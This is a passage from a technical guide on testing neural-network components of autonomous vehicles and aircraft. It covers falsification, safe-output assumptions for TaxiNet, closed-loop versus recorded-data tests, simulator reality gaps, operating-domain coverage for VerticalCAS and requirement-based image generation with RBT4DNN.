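3. Keep the starting conditions from which the car stops with the perfect classifier and crashes with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
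4. Generate pictures that match this region and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Return those pictures to the full simulation to see whether the car crashes.

For the fourth step, they describe each picture with three numbers: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance and the brightness. They sample these numbers with sequences designed to cover the space evenly, because purely random points leave gaps.

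AlexNet, an older image classifier, missed a car in the middle of the road in dark pictures. The simulated car then crashed when it started at 25 mph from 40 metres away, at 27 mph from 45 metres and at 31 mph from 56 metres. Other misclassifications were harmless. When the car started at 28 mph from 50 metres away, it still stopped with almost 10 metres to spare. A newer classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, which made no difference because the radar covers that range. An ordinary accuracy test would count all these errors equally.

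Dreossi and colleagues also trained a small network to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator. It was 95% accurate on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images they found led to a collision.

The method's second step can miss the worst case, because a classifier that is always wrong isn't necessarily the most dangerous one. In a system with a tracker, a classifier that alternates between right and wrong answers can have effects that one that is always right or always wrong doesn't, as with the detector that misses every fifth frame. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding a few intermittent error patterns to the second simulation.

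### Computing which outputs are safe

If the model of a system is simple enough, engineers can compute every dangerous output instead of searching for examples. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. The system-level safety requirements are that the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and its heading within 35 degrees of it.

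The researchers leave the network out of the analysis and model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite-state machine. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it is heading left, straight or right. The network can therefore give nine outputs, and the analysis allows any of them at any time. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states and removes every output that would lead to one. The outputs that remain define the weakest assumption on the network, which is the least restrictive condition that still guarantees safety. If the assumption can refer to the aircraft's true position as well as the network's estimates, a network satisfies it exactly when the modelled system is safe.

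The coarsest model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, while the assumption based on the network's estimates alone has 7. With 101 position bands, which give 303 possible outputs, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Computing this larger assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive rules for single images, which testers can use as an oracle. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and is heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right. It must now turn left. Three of the nine outputs make the controller do so:

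- on the right, heading right (the correct answer)
- on the right, heading straight
- in the centre, heading right.

The other six outputs send the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. This oracle differs from a limit on the size of the error because an output that is wrong by 10 metres can pass, while one with exactly the right position fails if it puts the heading on the wrong side.

The difference is large. The study lists how often TaxiNet confused the bands in a set of 11,108 images. Based on those rates, and if errors in position and heading are independent, as the study assumes, TaxiNet gives the exactly correct output in this situation only 31% of the time, but a safe one 74% of the time. The usual accuracy test therefore overstates the problem, though a 26% chance of a dangerous output is still far too high.

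The assumption depends heavily on the aircraft model. A network that always outputs "in the centre, heading straight" satisfies the version based on estimates alone, because the modelled aircraft starts on the centre line and never drifts, so it stays safe if the controller never turns. With the same network, a real aircraft in a crosswind would leave the taxiway. Engineers who use such an assumption as a requirement should first add drift and other disturbances to the model.

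In a companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) estimate how likely the system is to fail. They replace the camera and network with a table of probabilities from the same 11,108 images. With position divided into five bands, TaxiNet output the correct band for 62.4% of the images and the correct heading for 70.0%. When the aircraft was heading straight, for instance, the output was straight 67.5% of the time, left 30.4% and right 2.1%. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps.

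The study also tests a run-time guard, which rejects an image if the network's internal values match a pattern associated with large errors. The system reads the camera again after each rejection and aborts after several. The guard accepts 82.1% of the images. Accuracy on these is 65.8% for position and 76.0% for heading, and the calculated risk falls.

Like the paper derivations, the calculation assumes that errors in successive readings are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but could do so for only four steps within a two-hour limit. The intervals also leave out any type of misclassification that never occurred in the data.

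*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also starts from a set of unsafe states that the whole system must avoid, but it aims to correct the perception output while the system runs.

### Recorded data against closed-loop tests

TaxiNet's probabilities come from a fixed set of images. In operation, a wrong output moves the aircraft, so the next image shows the taxiway from a new position. The aircraft reaches the outermost position bands after earlier errors. These bands had the fewest images, 398 on the left and 629 on the right, and TaxiNet identified them correctly only 25% and 36% of the time.

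Unlike a test on recorded data (also called an open-loop or offline test), a closed-loop test includes this effect, because the model's outputs change the system's behaviour and therefore the model's later inputs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why the two kinds of test can disagree. Recorded-data scores often penalise a driving model for choosing a path that differs from the recorded one but is equally good, and recorded traffic usually cannot react to what the model does. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller and on chance events in the simulator.

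*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared tests on recorded data with closed-loop tests for networks that steer a simulated car. Many safety violations in the closed-loop tests did not show up in tests on recorded data, but large errors on recorded data always led to severe violations in the closed loop. These results suggest that engineers can use recorded data to reject a bad model without running the simulation, but not to show that a model is safe.

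More recent comparisons show that the choice of score matters a great deal. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for models that plan a car's path. One common recorded-data score is the average distance between the model's path and the path a human driver took. For the seven models with this score, the recorded-data and closed-loop rankings disagree on 10 of the 21 possible pairs, so the score predicts which of two models will do better in closed loop about as well as chance. (The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but its own table yields −0.14. A perfect predictor would give −1.) UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven and the second-worst closed-loop score.

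NAVSIM, a newer recorded-data benchmark, also checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Its score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models and only 3 of 28 pairs in the wrong order. Its collision component alone had a correlation of just 0.45. Avoiding collisions still matters, but all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that component, and the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive, the model with the best collision score, fell from third to fifth place because it drove too cautiously. A safety assessor should therefore compare the recorded-data collision score with closed-loop collisions and ignore the overall ranking.

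*DriveE2E* (2025) also found that different models did best in each kind of test. VAD had the smallest path error on recorded data, while UniAD drove best in the closed loop. The model with the largest path error also drove worst in the closed loop, which fits the pattern Ul Haq and colleagues found.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, made the comparison with a real car. They studied 72 ways of degrading camera images or lidar data, such as fog, blur and missing points. They applied these first to recordings and then, where the computer could run them fast enough, to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. The camera data went to a network that steers directly, and the lidar data went to a conventional system that detects obstacles and plans around them.

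For the camera network, the error on recordings correlated with the failure rate on the road at 0.56, but none of the five worst cases on the recordings was among the five worst on the road. For the lidar system, the correlation was 0.40, and two of the five worst cases matched. The four camera perturbations with the largest average errors all caused failures, as the 2021 study would predict. Among the rest, a larger average error did not always mean more failures. Simulated raindrops caused eight times the average error of a high-pass filter, but the car completed the route with the raindrops at full strength and failed 96% of the way through with the filter.

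The lidar results show that counting detections can be misleading. Randomly removing points reduced detections by about a quarter, yet the car completed its route at every strength. Adding noise to the points on nearby vehicles reduced detections by only 6%, but the runs ended in collision at every strength. In several tests, vehicles briefly disappeared from the detector's output, which Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest may be enough to cause a collision. They tested one car on one street, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

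### How far to trust the simulator

Closed-loop tests on real roads are slow and dangerous, so most take place in simulation. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners, about 30% of participants stressed the lack of dynamic simulation, and some who test control software wanted more precise models of how vehicles move.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car on indoor tracks to measure three gaps between simulation and reality. They measured the actuation gap by sending identical throttle, brake and steering commands to the real and simulated cars and comparing their movements. They measured the perception gap by comparing real and simulated sensor data from the same positions. For the behaviour gap, they ran the same driving scenarios with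 both cars and compared their paths and failures.

They also tested two intermediate set-ups. In one, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car used its real sensors and the computer inserted virtual objects into the sensor data. The table shows the number of failed runs in the three cases where the results differed.

| System and scenario | Real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
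|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed real failures and produced failures that never happened on the track. The samples are small, and a difference of 4 failures in 8 runs against none could be chance (p ≈ 0.08 by Fisher's exact test). The difference for the camera network on the bend, 5 failures in 5 runs against none, is much harder to explain by chance.

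The researchers could trace the cause of the lidar system's real-world failures by bypassing perception and giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real and simulated cars then each completed all eight runs, and the difference between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulated sensors had been too good to reproduce the perception errors that caused the real failures.

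This is a reason to inject errors measured on real sensor data rather than rely on a simulator to produce them. It also means that engineers should check a misclassified picture found by compositional falsification against a real photograph of a similar scene before treating it as a fault in the model.

Injecting measured errors doesn't remove the actuation gap. The simulated model car turned left with a radius of 0.98 metres, while the real one needed 1.79 metres. Such differences change the model's error limits. If the simulator in the braking example uses a deceleration of 7 m/s² but the real car achieves only 6 m/s², the braking distance grows from 14 to 16.3 metres, and the detector can miss only 20 frames instead of 25. A detector that missed 23 frames would pass in simulation, but the real car would hit the pedestrian. Engineers can avoid this by measuring the real car's braking first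 and setting the limit from the weakest deceleration they expect within the ODD.

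## Dividing the operating conditions into cases to be tested

A detector's error limits depend on the conditions. In the braking example, the detector can miss at most 25 frames on a dry road but only 2 on a wet one, so testers need to know which conditions to test separately. An ODD such as "city streets, day and night, dry or raining" contains an unlimited number of situations. To turn it into a finite list, engineers choose the attributes that matter, set a range for each, remove combinations that cannot occur, and divide what remains into bins. Each combination of bins is one case to test.

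### Choosing attributes and ranges

Engineers start from the operating conditions of the whole system, but the model needs a more detailed description of its own. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, set out a process for deriving one from the other. The two can look quite different. A collision-avoidance system operates in certain weather and airspace, while the neural network inside it may receive only a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's relative altitude. Its ODD is then a set of ranges for those numbers. A camera network receives pixels, for which nobody can set useful ranges, so engineers describe the scene instead, with attributes such as lighting and distance. (The terms differ too. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, uses "ODD" only for the model and calls the system's conditions the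 "operational domain", whereas car makers use "ODD" for the whole system.)

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a method that selects ODD attributes and refines their boundaries by tracing hazards back to their causes. In the braking example, the attributes should include whether the road is wet, and the speed range depends on it. The car can't stop in time on a wet road above about 14.3 m/s (51 km/h), so the ODD should exclude faster driving there, a limit an engineer would miss by setting each range separately.

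Some combinations are impossible or nearly impossible. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use a tool that finds missing combinations in a test set and suggests new ones. They give "sunny with snow and a rainbow" as an example suggestion, and advise filtering the suggestions by likelihood. Removing a combination merely because nobody has seen it is riskier. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) describes a grid that leaves out every situation not observed during testing, and acknowledges that this can omit rare but dangerous ones.

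### Partial operational domains

In the lane-centring case, Shahbeigi and colleagues build the list of conditions gradually. They draw each partial operational domain as a tree, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The first tree might have sun as its only weather. Engineers then change one attribute, say from sun to rain, to get a second tree, and merge the two so that weather includes both. They continue until the merged tree contains every part of the ODD that affects the model. They also link each accuracy requirement to the domains in which it must hold.

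Road surface quality affects lane detection, so it goes into the tree. Ambient temperature may not. If it doesn't, engineers leave it out of the tree but tag it in the ODD. Without the tag, someone comparing the tree with the ODD couldn't tell whether temperature was left out deliberately or by mistake.

The merged tree can look more complete than it is. Suppose engineers have considered sun by day, rain by day and sun at night. The tree then lists sun, rain, day and night, although nobody has considered rain at night. Engineers therefore also need to keep the list of separate domains.

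A grid can list the combinations of operating conditions explicitly. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) uses grids for the condition of a car's camera. It sorts 22 sources of image degradation into five groups, gives each source two or three states, and lists the combinations within each group. The "usage" group, which includes lens scratches and obstructions, has 144 possible combinations, of which the paper keeps 108. The other groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24. Each row of a grid is a partial operational domain, and a requirement such as "identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres" must hold in every row it specifies.

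The five grids have 252 rows in total, while a single grid combining all the groups would have 80,621,568. The total is manageable because the five grids leave out combinations across groups, such as a scratched lens in low light. That combination occurs on real cars, and a scratch that is harmless by day may matter at night.

### VerticalCAS: from 55 million combinations to 76,416

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) respond to EASA's demand that test data cover the whole ODD in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). They require tests for every combination of operating conditions that remains after a series of reductions. Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses neural networks to advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close.

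The method's first step merges related attributes, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. VerticalCAS has only five inputs, so the team skips this step. The table shows the inputs and their bins.

| Input | Range | Bins | Bins after fixing two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
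| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Stefani and colleagues fix the intruder's vertical speed because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios. They fix the previous advisory because it keeps the advice from switching back and forth and does not describe the aircraft's positions. These two decisions remove 99.7% of the combinations, far more than any later step.

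The next step is dependency analysis, the search for relationships between the inputs. Some relationships follow from physics and give exact limits. Others have to be estimated from data and show only that a combination of inputs is unlikely, so it must still be tested if the tests are to cover every possible case. The study uses two physical relationships and turns each into a constraint.

The first constraint concerns altitude. A near collision means that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically at their closest approach. With τ seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet a minute, the aircraft can get that close only if the altitude difference is now at most

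*h*ₘₐₓ(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200τ/60) feet.

With 3 seconds left, the limit is 260 feet. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole altitude range remains. The second constraint removes every state in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the lower one is descending.

Together, the constraints leave 76,416 combinations, a reduction of 60.2%. Recalculating with the midpoint of each bin gives the same number. In that recalculation, the altitude limit removes 20% of the combinations, leaving 152,832, and the second constraint then removes half of those.

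Stefani and colleagues state that no safety-relevant combination is lost, but the second constraint removes some. For example, an aircraft 15 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet a minute is moving away from it, but 10 seconds later the two are only 32 feet apart. Calculated from the same midpoints, about 470 of the removed combinations end within 100 feet if neither aircraft changes its vertical speed. Engineers could keep these by removing a diverging state only when the predicted separation is more than 100 feet, which would add less than 1% to the list.

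Fixing two inputs, the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory, leaves a larger gap, because the network still receives both in flight. A test set could cover all 76,416 combinations without including any climbing intruders.

A combination counts as covered if at least one data point from a simulation falls inside it, and coverage is

*r* = (required combinations covered) / (all required combinations).

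The method requires *r* = 1. The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations before the constraints (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 after them (2.6%). The low coverage is unsurprising, since nobody had designed those simulations for it.

The most useful result is the list of 74,415 uncovered combinations. Engineers can convert these into new starting positions and speeds, simulate them, and repeat the analysis until none remain. This should take far fewer than 74,415 simulations, because one simulated encounter passes through many combinations as the time to closest approach decreases.

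### All combinations, all pairs or a realistic mix

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as attributes are added. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every combination of values of any *t* attributes appears in at least one test. With *t* = 2, this is pairwise testing. Suppose a pedestrian detector has three attributes with two values each: day or night, dry or rain, and a pedestrian who is fully visible or partly hidden. Full combination needs 8 tests, but 4 are enough to include every pair:

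- day, dry, fully visible
- day, rain, partly hidden
- night, dry, partly hidden
- night, rain, fully visible.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage as the share of valid *t*-way combinations that appear in a data set. These four tests have 100% two-way coverage (12 of 12 pairs) but 50% three-way coverage (4 of 8 combinations). One of the missing combinations is a partly hidden pedestrian at night in the rain, which is probably the hardest of the eight.

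The number of tests that pairwise testing avoids grows quickly with the number of attributes. For ten attributes with two values each, 6 tests can cover every pair of values from different attributes, while testing every combination takes 1,024. For the five inputs of VerticalCAS, pairwise testing needs at least 6,000 tests (100 altitude bins times 60 time bins) instead of 55 million.

Testers can also sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose that 20% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night, 10% in rain and 5% with a partly hidden pedestrian, and that these conditions are independent. Suppose also that the detector fails only when all three coincide, which happens in 0.1% of encounters. The table compares what the three methods would find.

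| Method | Tests | Tests with a hidden pedestrian at night in rain | Share of tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full combination | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Pairwise | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Sampling by frequency | 1,000 | 1 on average, with a 37% chance of none | 0.1% on average |

Only sampling conditions by how often they occur estimates the failure rate correctly, but even with 1,000 tests it has a 37% chance of missing the fault. Testing every combination of conditions finds the fault with 8 tests but greatly overstates how often the fault would cause a failure in operation.

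The case for combinatorial testing comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that in a web server, a single value triggered about 40% of the failures, two values together another 30%, and three or fewer almost 90% in total. *Autonomous Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, states that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors. It also lists studies on driving systems, including a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which three-way testing found every type of fault, while random and search-based testing did not always do so.

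Testing all pairs of attribute values may well not be enough for driving. NIST describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Tests that covered all pairs, or even all triples, could have missed this combination. A learned component's failure may also depend on something no attribute describes, such as the pattern on a coat, and the six-factor rule doesn't help if one of the factors is missing from the list.

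Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues for sampling test conditions according to how often they occur in use. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86% if those numbers are reversed. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that combinatorial selection, which ignores how common each condition is, cannot support a claim about accuracy in use.

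Testers can correct the raw score by weighting the test results, as Wiesbrock points out for the two testers. In the pedestrian example, the failed combination has a weight of 0.001, so testing all combinations gives a weighted failure rate of 0.1%, which is correct. Weighting can't correct the pairwise result, because the pairwise tests don't include the failing combination.

The frequencies are often guesses. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the DLR team, takes its target distributions for VerticalCAS from expert judgement. The existing data filled almost 90% of the bins for relative altitude, but most of it lay within 500 feet of the intruder, whereas the experts had assumed a much wider spread. The fit was a failure by one of the paper's two measures and good by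 the other. High coverage of one input also does not mean that combinations of inputs are well covered, since nearly the same inputs had a combined coverage of 2.6%.

Engineers can use both approaches in turn. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure that first selects combinations of bins and then draws exact values within them, often from real-world distributions. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering two- or three-way combinations of the most influential attributes, with additional tests at bin boundaries. For a safety requirement, it makes sense to select combinations to find the dangerous conditions and use frequencies to judge how much each condition adds to the risk.

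### Does covering more situations find more faults?

Situation coverage is the share of possible situations that a test set includes. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) tested whether higher coverage reveals more faults. They divided three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its target, into six levels each, which gave 216 situations. One test generator ran a random map only if the map produced a situation not yet covered, and the other ran every map. They planted seven faults in the car's software and gave both generators the same computing time.

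The first generator covered about 80% of the situations and the second 36%, yet both found all seven faults. Each map revealed an average of 5.05 faults with the first generator and 4.50 with the second. In further runs, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests found a fault. The experiment may have been too easy, because the faults were simple to trigger and about a third of runs had an accident even without a planted fault. The three distances were also chosen largely for convenience. A full grid can still be of little use if its attributes have little connection to the faults.

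Proma (2026), in *Targeting the Right Situations*, selected test situations by risk for a simulated drone in an underground mine. Rules based on expert knowledge gave each situation a risk score, with high scores for conditions such as narrow, dark tunnels, and the tests used only situations scoring above 0.7. In ten runs for each of five planted faults, these tests detected the fault 48 times out of 50, compared with 12 out of 50 for randomly chosen situations.

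This is a large difference, but the faults were in conventional control software, and random testing still found four of the five at least once. Proma also does not report any runs of the fault-free drone in the high-risk situations, so the tunnels rather than the faults may have caused some of the failures. The result supports testing dangerous conditions more heavily, as the simulations of error limits also suggest, but it does not show that testers can skip the other conditions.

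### One test in a bin

A bin counts as covered once a test falls in it, but the model may still be wrong elsewhere in the bin. If a detector fails on 10% of the images in a bin, a test on one randomly chosen image has a 90% chance of passing. Hawkins and Alexander note that treating each bin as one case assumes the system behaves the same way throughout it. Stefani and colleagues likewise describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

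The assumption is often reasonable for ordinary software. The altitude switch treats 1,500 feet and 1,400 feet alike because its rule has only one threshold, at 2,000 feet. A network has no such visible thresholds. In VerticalCAS, a bin spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time, and the advice could change from "climb" to "descend" somewhere inside it. The assumption is much less reasonable for a camera bin such as "night, rain, partly hidden pedestrian", because streets, coats and headlights can vary so widely within it.

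Wiesbrock would keep dividing the bins until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one, but concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. A more practical approach is to run several tests in each bin, including some near its edges, and divide any bin in which passes and failures cluster in different places. The number of tests a bin needs depends on the failure rate the requirement allows.

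### Neuron coverage

Bins describe only the conditions outside the model. Researchers have also looked for a measure of what tests exercise inside it, similar to code coverage for software. Simple neuron coverage, which Wiesbrock traces to Pei and colleagues, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates, usually above a set threshold. The threshold is used because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Later versions consider how strongly neurons activate, or adapt the aviation rule that tests must show that each condition can change a decision by itself.

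A high neuron coverage score can be misleading. In a small invented network, neuron A activates when it detects legs, neuron B activates when it detects wheels, and the network reports a pedestrian if A − B is above zero. A picture of someone walking gives A = 1 and B = 0, so the network correctly reports a pedestrian. A picture of a parked bicycle gives A = 0 and B = 1, so it correctly reports none. These two tests activate both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. But a picture of a person pushing a bicycle gives A = 1 and B = 1, so A − B is zero and the network misses the person. Pairwise testing with "person" and "bicycle" as attributes would have included this case.

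NIST considers it "far from clear" that neuron coverage has a significant relationship with correctness and safety. It compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, which only checks that each line of code has run and is a poor guide to test quality even in ordinary software. NIST's view is an expert judgement, and it cites no experiment to support it. Wiesbrock is slightly more favourable and accepts that such tests can point to systematic errors, but does not accept that they can show a model is valid for its intended use.

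Sahu and Carlan use neuron coverage more modestly, looking at patterns of neuron activation to identify features that the test data may lack. They combine this with coverage of labelled conditions and with added noise, and keep new data that lower the model's score. In their two case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, the models scored worse on the enlarged test sets. This was to be expected because the process favours data that lower the score, and it does not show how much neuron coverage contributed. Testers can reasonably use neuron coverage to find further test cases, but they have little basis for using it to decide when to stop testing.

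## Producing test inputs and judging the model's outputs

To test a bin such as "night, rain, partly hidden pedestrian", testers need images that belong in it and a rule for judging the model's answers, called an oracle. When a requirement is written as a precondition and a postcondition, the precondition determines which inputs testers need, and the postcondition serves as the oracle.

### From a traffic law to a test

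*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tests a network that steers and accelerates a car based on camera images. One rule is that if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the network shall not accelerate the car. Testers need images that show such a vehicle. The oracle is a single line of code that checks whether the network's acceleration output is zero or less, so testers don't have to work out the ideal acceleration for each image.

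The rule is based on the Code of Virginia's *Following too closely* section, which forbids drivers from following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", given the speed, traffic and road conditions. No program can check that wording directly, but Virginia's driver's manual gives a more concrete standard of a two-, three- or four-second gap.

The 10-metre rule is deliberately weaker than the law in two ways. It applies in fewer situations, since a two-second gap is 28 metres even at 50 km/h, and it forbids acceleration but does not require braking. Mozumder and colleagues want every failed test to be a breach of the law as well, so that developers can treat it as a real fault. A passed test does not show that the car obeyed the law. A car that follows 30 metres behind another on a motorway breaks the law, but the 10-metre rule does not apply to it.

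At low speed, however, the rule is stricter than the law. Below 18 km/h, a two-second gap is shorter than 10 metres. When a queue moves off at a traffic light, drivers lawfully accelerate with a car 6 metres ahead, and a network that did the same would fail the test. Adding "and the car is travelling faster than 18 km/h" to the precondition would fix this, but a single camera image does not show the car's own speed, so testers would have to record it with each image.

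The same division works outside driving. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) turns written scenarios into tests for an app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden. The model's input in each scenario becomes the test data, and the required response becomes the pass condition. For example, the model must correctly identify at least 90% of flowers wherever in the garden a visitor takes the photo, so testers group the photos by garden section and check that the model reaches 90% in each. They also record the context, such as normal operation on a cheap loaned device with 512 MB of memory. Some failures come from the context alone, and a test on a developer's workstation would miss them.

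### RBT4DNN: generating images from the precondition

Recorded data may contain few images that meet a given precondition. RBT4DNN produces more by adapting an image generator to each one:

1. Engineers write the precondition using a glossary of features that are either present or absent, such as "in the same lane". They can combine terms with "and", "or" and "not". "Within 10 metres" is shorthand for three narrower terms: within 4 metres, 4 to 7 metres, or 7 to 10 metres.
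2. A program labels every training image with the glossary terms that apply to it.
3. The program selects the training images that meet the precondition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Each image has the text of the precondition as its caption. The fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones alone.
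4. Testers give the tuned generator the precondition as a prompt and random noise as a starting point. Each new starting point yields a new image. They run the component on the images and check its outputs against the postcondition.

The labelling method depends on the type of image. For handwritten digits, Mozumder and colleagues measure thickness, slant and height, and assign terms such as "very thick" to ranges of these measurements. For driving images, they use a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image and the relations between them. If the graph places the test car in lane 1 and another car in lane 2, and lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, the program derives that the other car is in the lane to the left of the test car. For faces and animals, they ask a vision-language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal has feathers.

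Without the fine-tuning, Flux produced road scenes that matched the prompt but not the camera's images. Some showed cars driving the wrong way, and the height of the viewpoint varied.

The evaluation covers 23 requirements on four sets of images. For each requirement, Mozumder and colleagues generated 1,000 tests and repeated this ten times.

| Images | Requirements | Example | Share of tests passed |
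|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6 | A very thick 7 must get the label 7 | Below 90% for thick 7s, 97% for the other five |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 6 | A person with glasses and a hat must get the label "eyeglasses" | Below 90% for two requirements with human labels, and for four with automatic labels |
| Simulated driving (SGSM) | 7 | The 10-metre rule | At least 99.7% for four requirements, below 90% for three, including the 10-metre rule |
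| Photographs of animals (ImageNet) | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get the label of some kind of bird | 93.7% to 99.5% across three classifiers |

On the first three sets, 91.9% of the generated images met their precondition. For driving, the average was 82.3%, and the rates for individual requirements ranged from 65% to 97%. Two older test generators did much worse, but they were not designed to target a precondition. Tuning a single generator for all the requirements at once also worked less well than tuning a separate one for each requirement.

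Mozumder and colleagues measured these match rates with other neural networks, which they trained to recognise each glossary term. These networks also make mistakes. When given real face images labelled as meeting the precondition, they classified only 85% as meeting it on average, though some of those labels were wrong. Of ten rejected images labelled as people with glasses and wavy hair, one showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair. For the driving requirement with the 65% match rate, most of the rejected images the researchers inspected seemed to meet the precondition, so the true rate is probably higher.

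The study measures realism with the kernel inception distance, which is lower when generated images look more like real ones. For digits and driving, fine-tuning reduced this distance by an average of 75% compared with prompting Flux alone. For faces, the reduction was only 1.3% with automatic labels and 26.4% with human labels, probably because Flux had already been trained on many faces.

The 10,885 "real" driving images used for training all come from the CARLA driving simulator. The tuned generator therefore imitates simulator images, which a tester could have taken directly from CARLA along with the exact distance to every vehicle. The experiment shows that the method works on road scenes, but the method's practical value would lie in applying it to images from real cameras, which the study does not do for driving.

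The diversity measure has a similar limitation. Mozumder and colleagues compare how often each glossary feature occurs in the generated images and in the training images that meet the same precondition. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two mixes are identical. It was at most 0.048 for digits and driving after fine-tuning, compared with 0.07 to 0.30 for Flux alone. But a generator scores well by reproducing the training mix, so if the training data have no wheelchair users at night, a generator with a perfect score produces none either.

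Fine-tuning took an average of 82.5 minutes per driving requirement on one high-end graphics processor, or just under ten hours for seven requirements. At that rate, fine-tuning for each of the 252 rows in the camera-condition grids of Shahbeigi and colleagues would take about two weeks.

### What the failed tests revealed

The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements on digits, faces and driving. Some failures came from faults in the network, such as the classifier missing obvious glasses on faces. Others came from faults in the requirement or the image.

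One driving requirement states that the car must decelerate if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network often failed this requirement, and the images it failed on showed a red light far down the road, where a driver might reasonably not be slowing yet. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding "within 25 metres" to the precondition. The test served as validation because it showed that the requirement did not match what its writers wanted.

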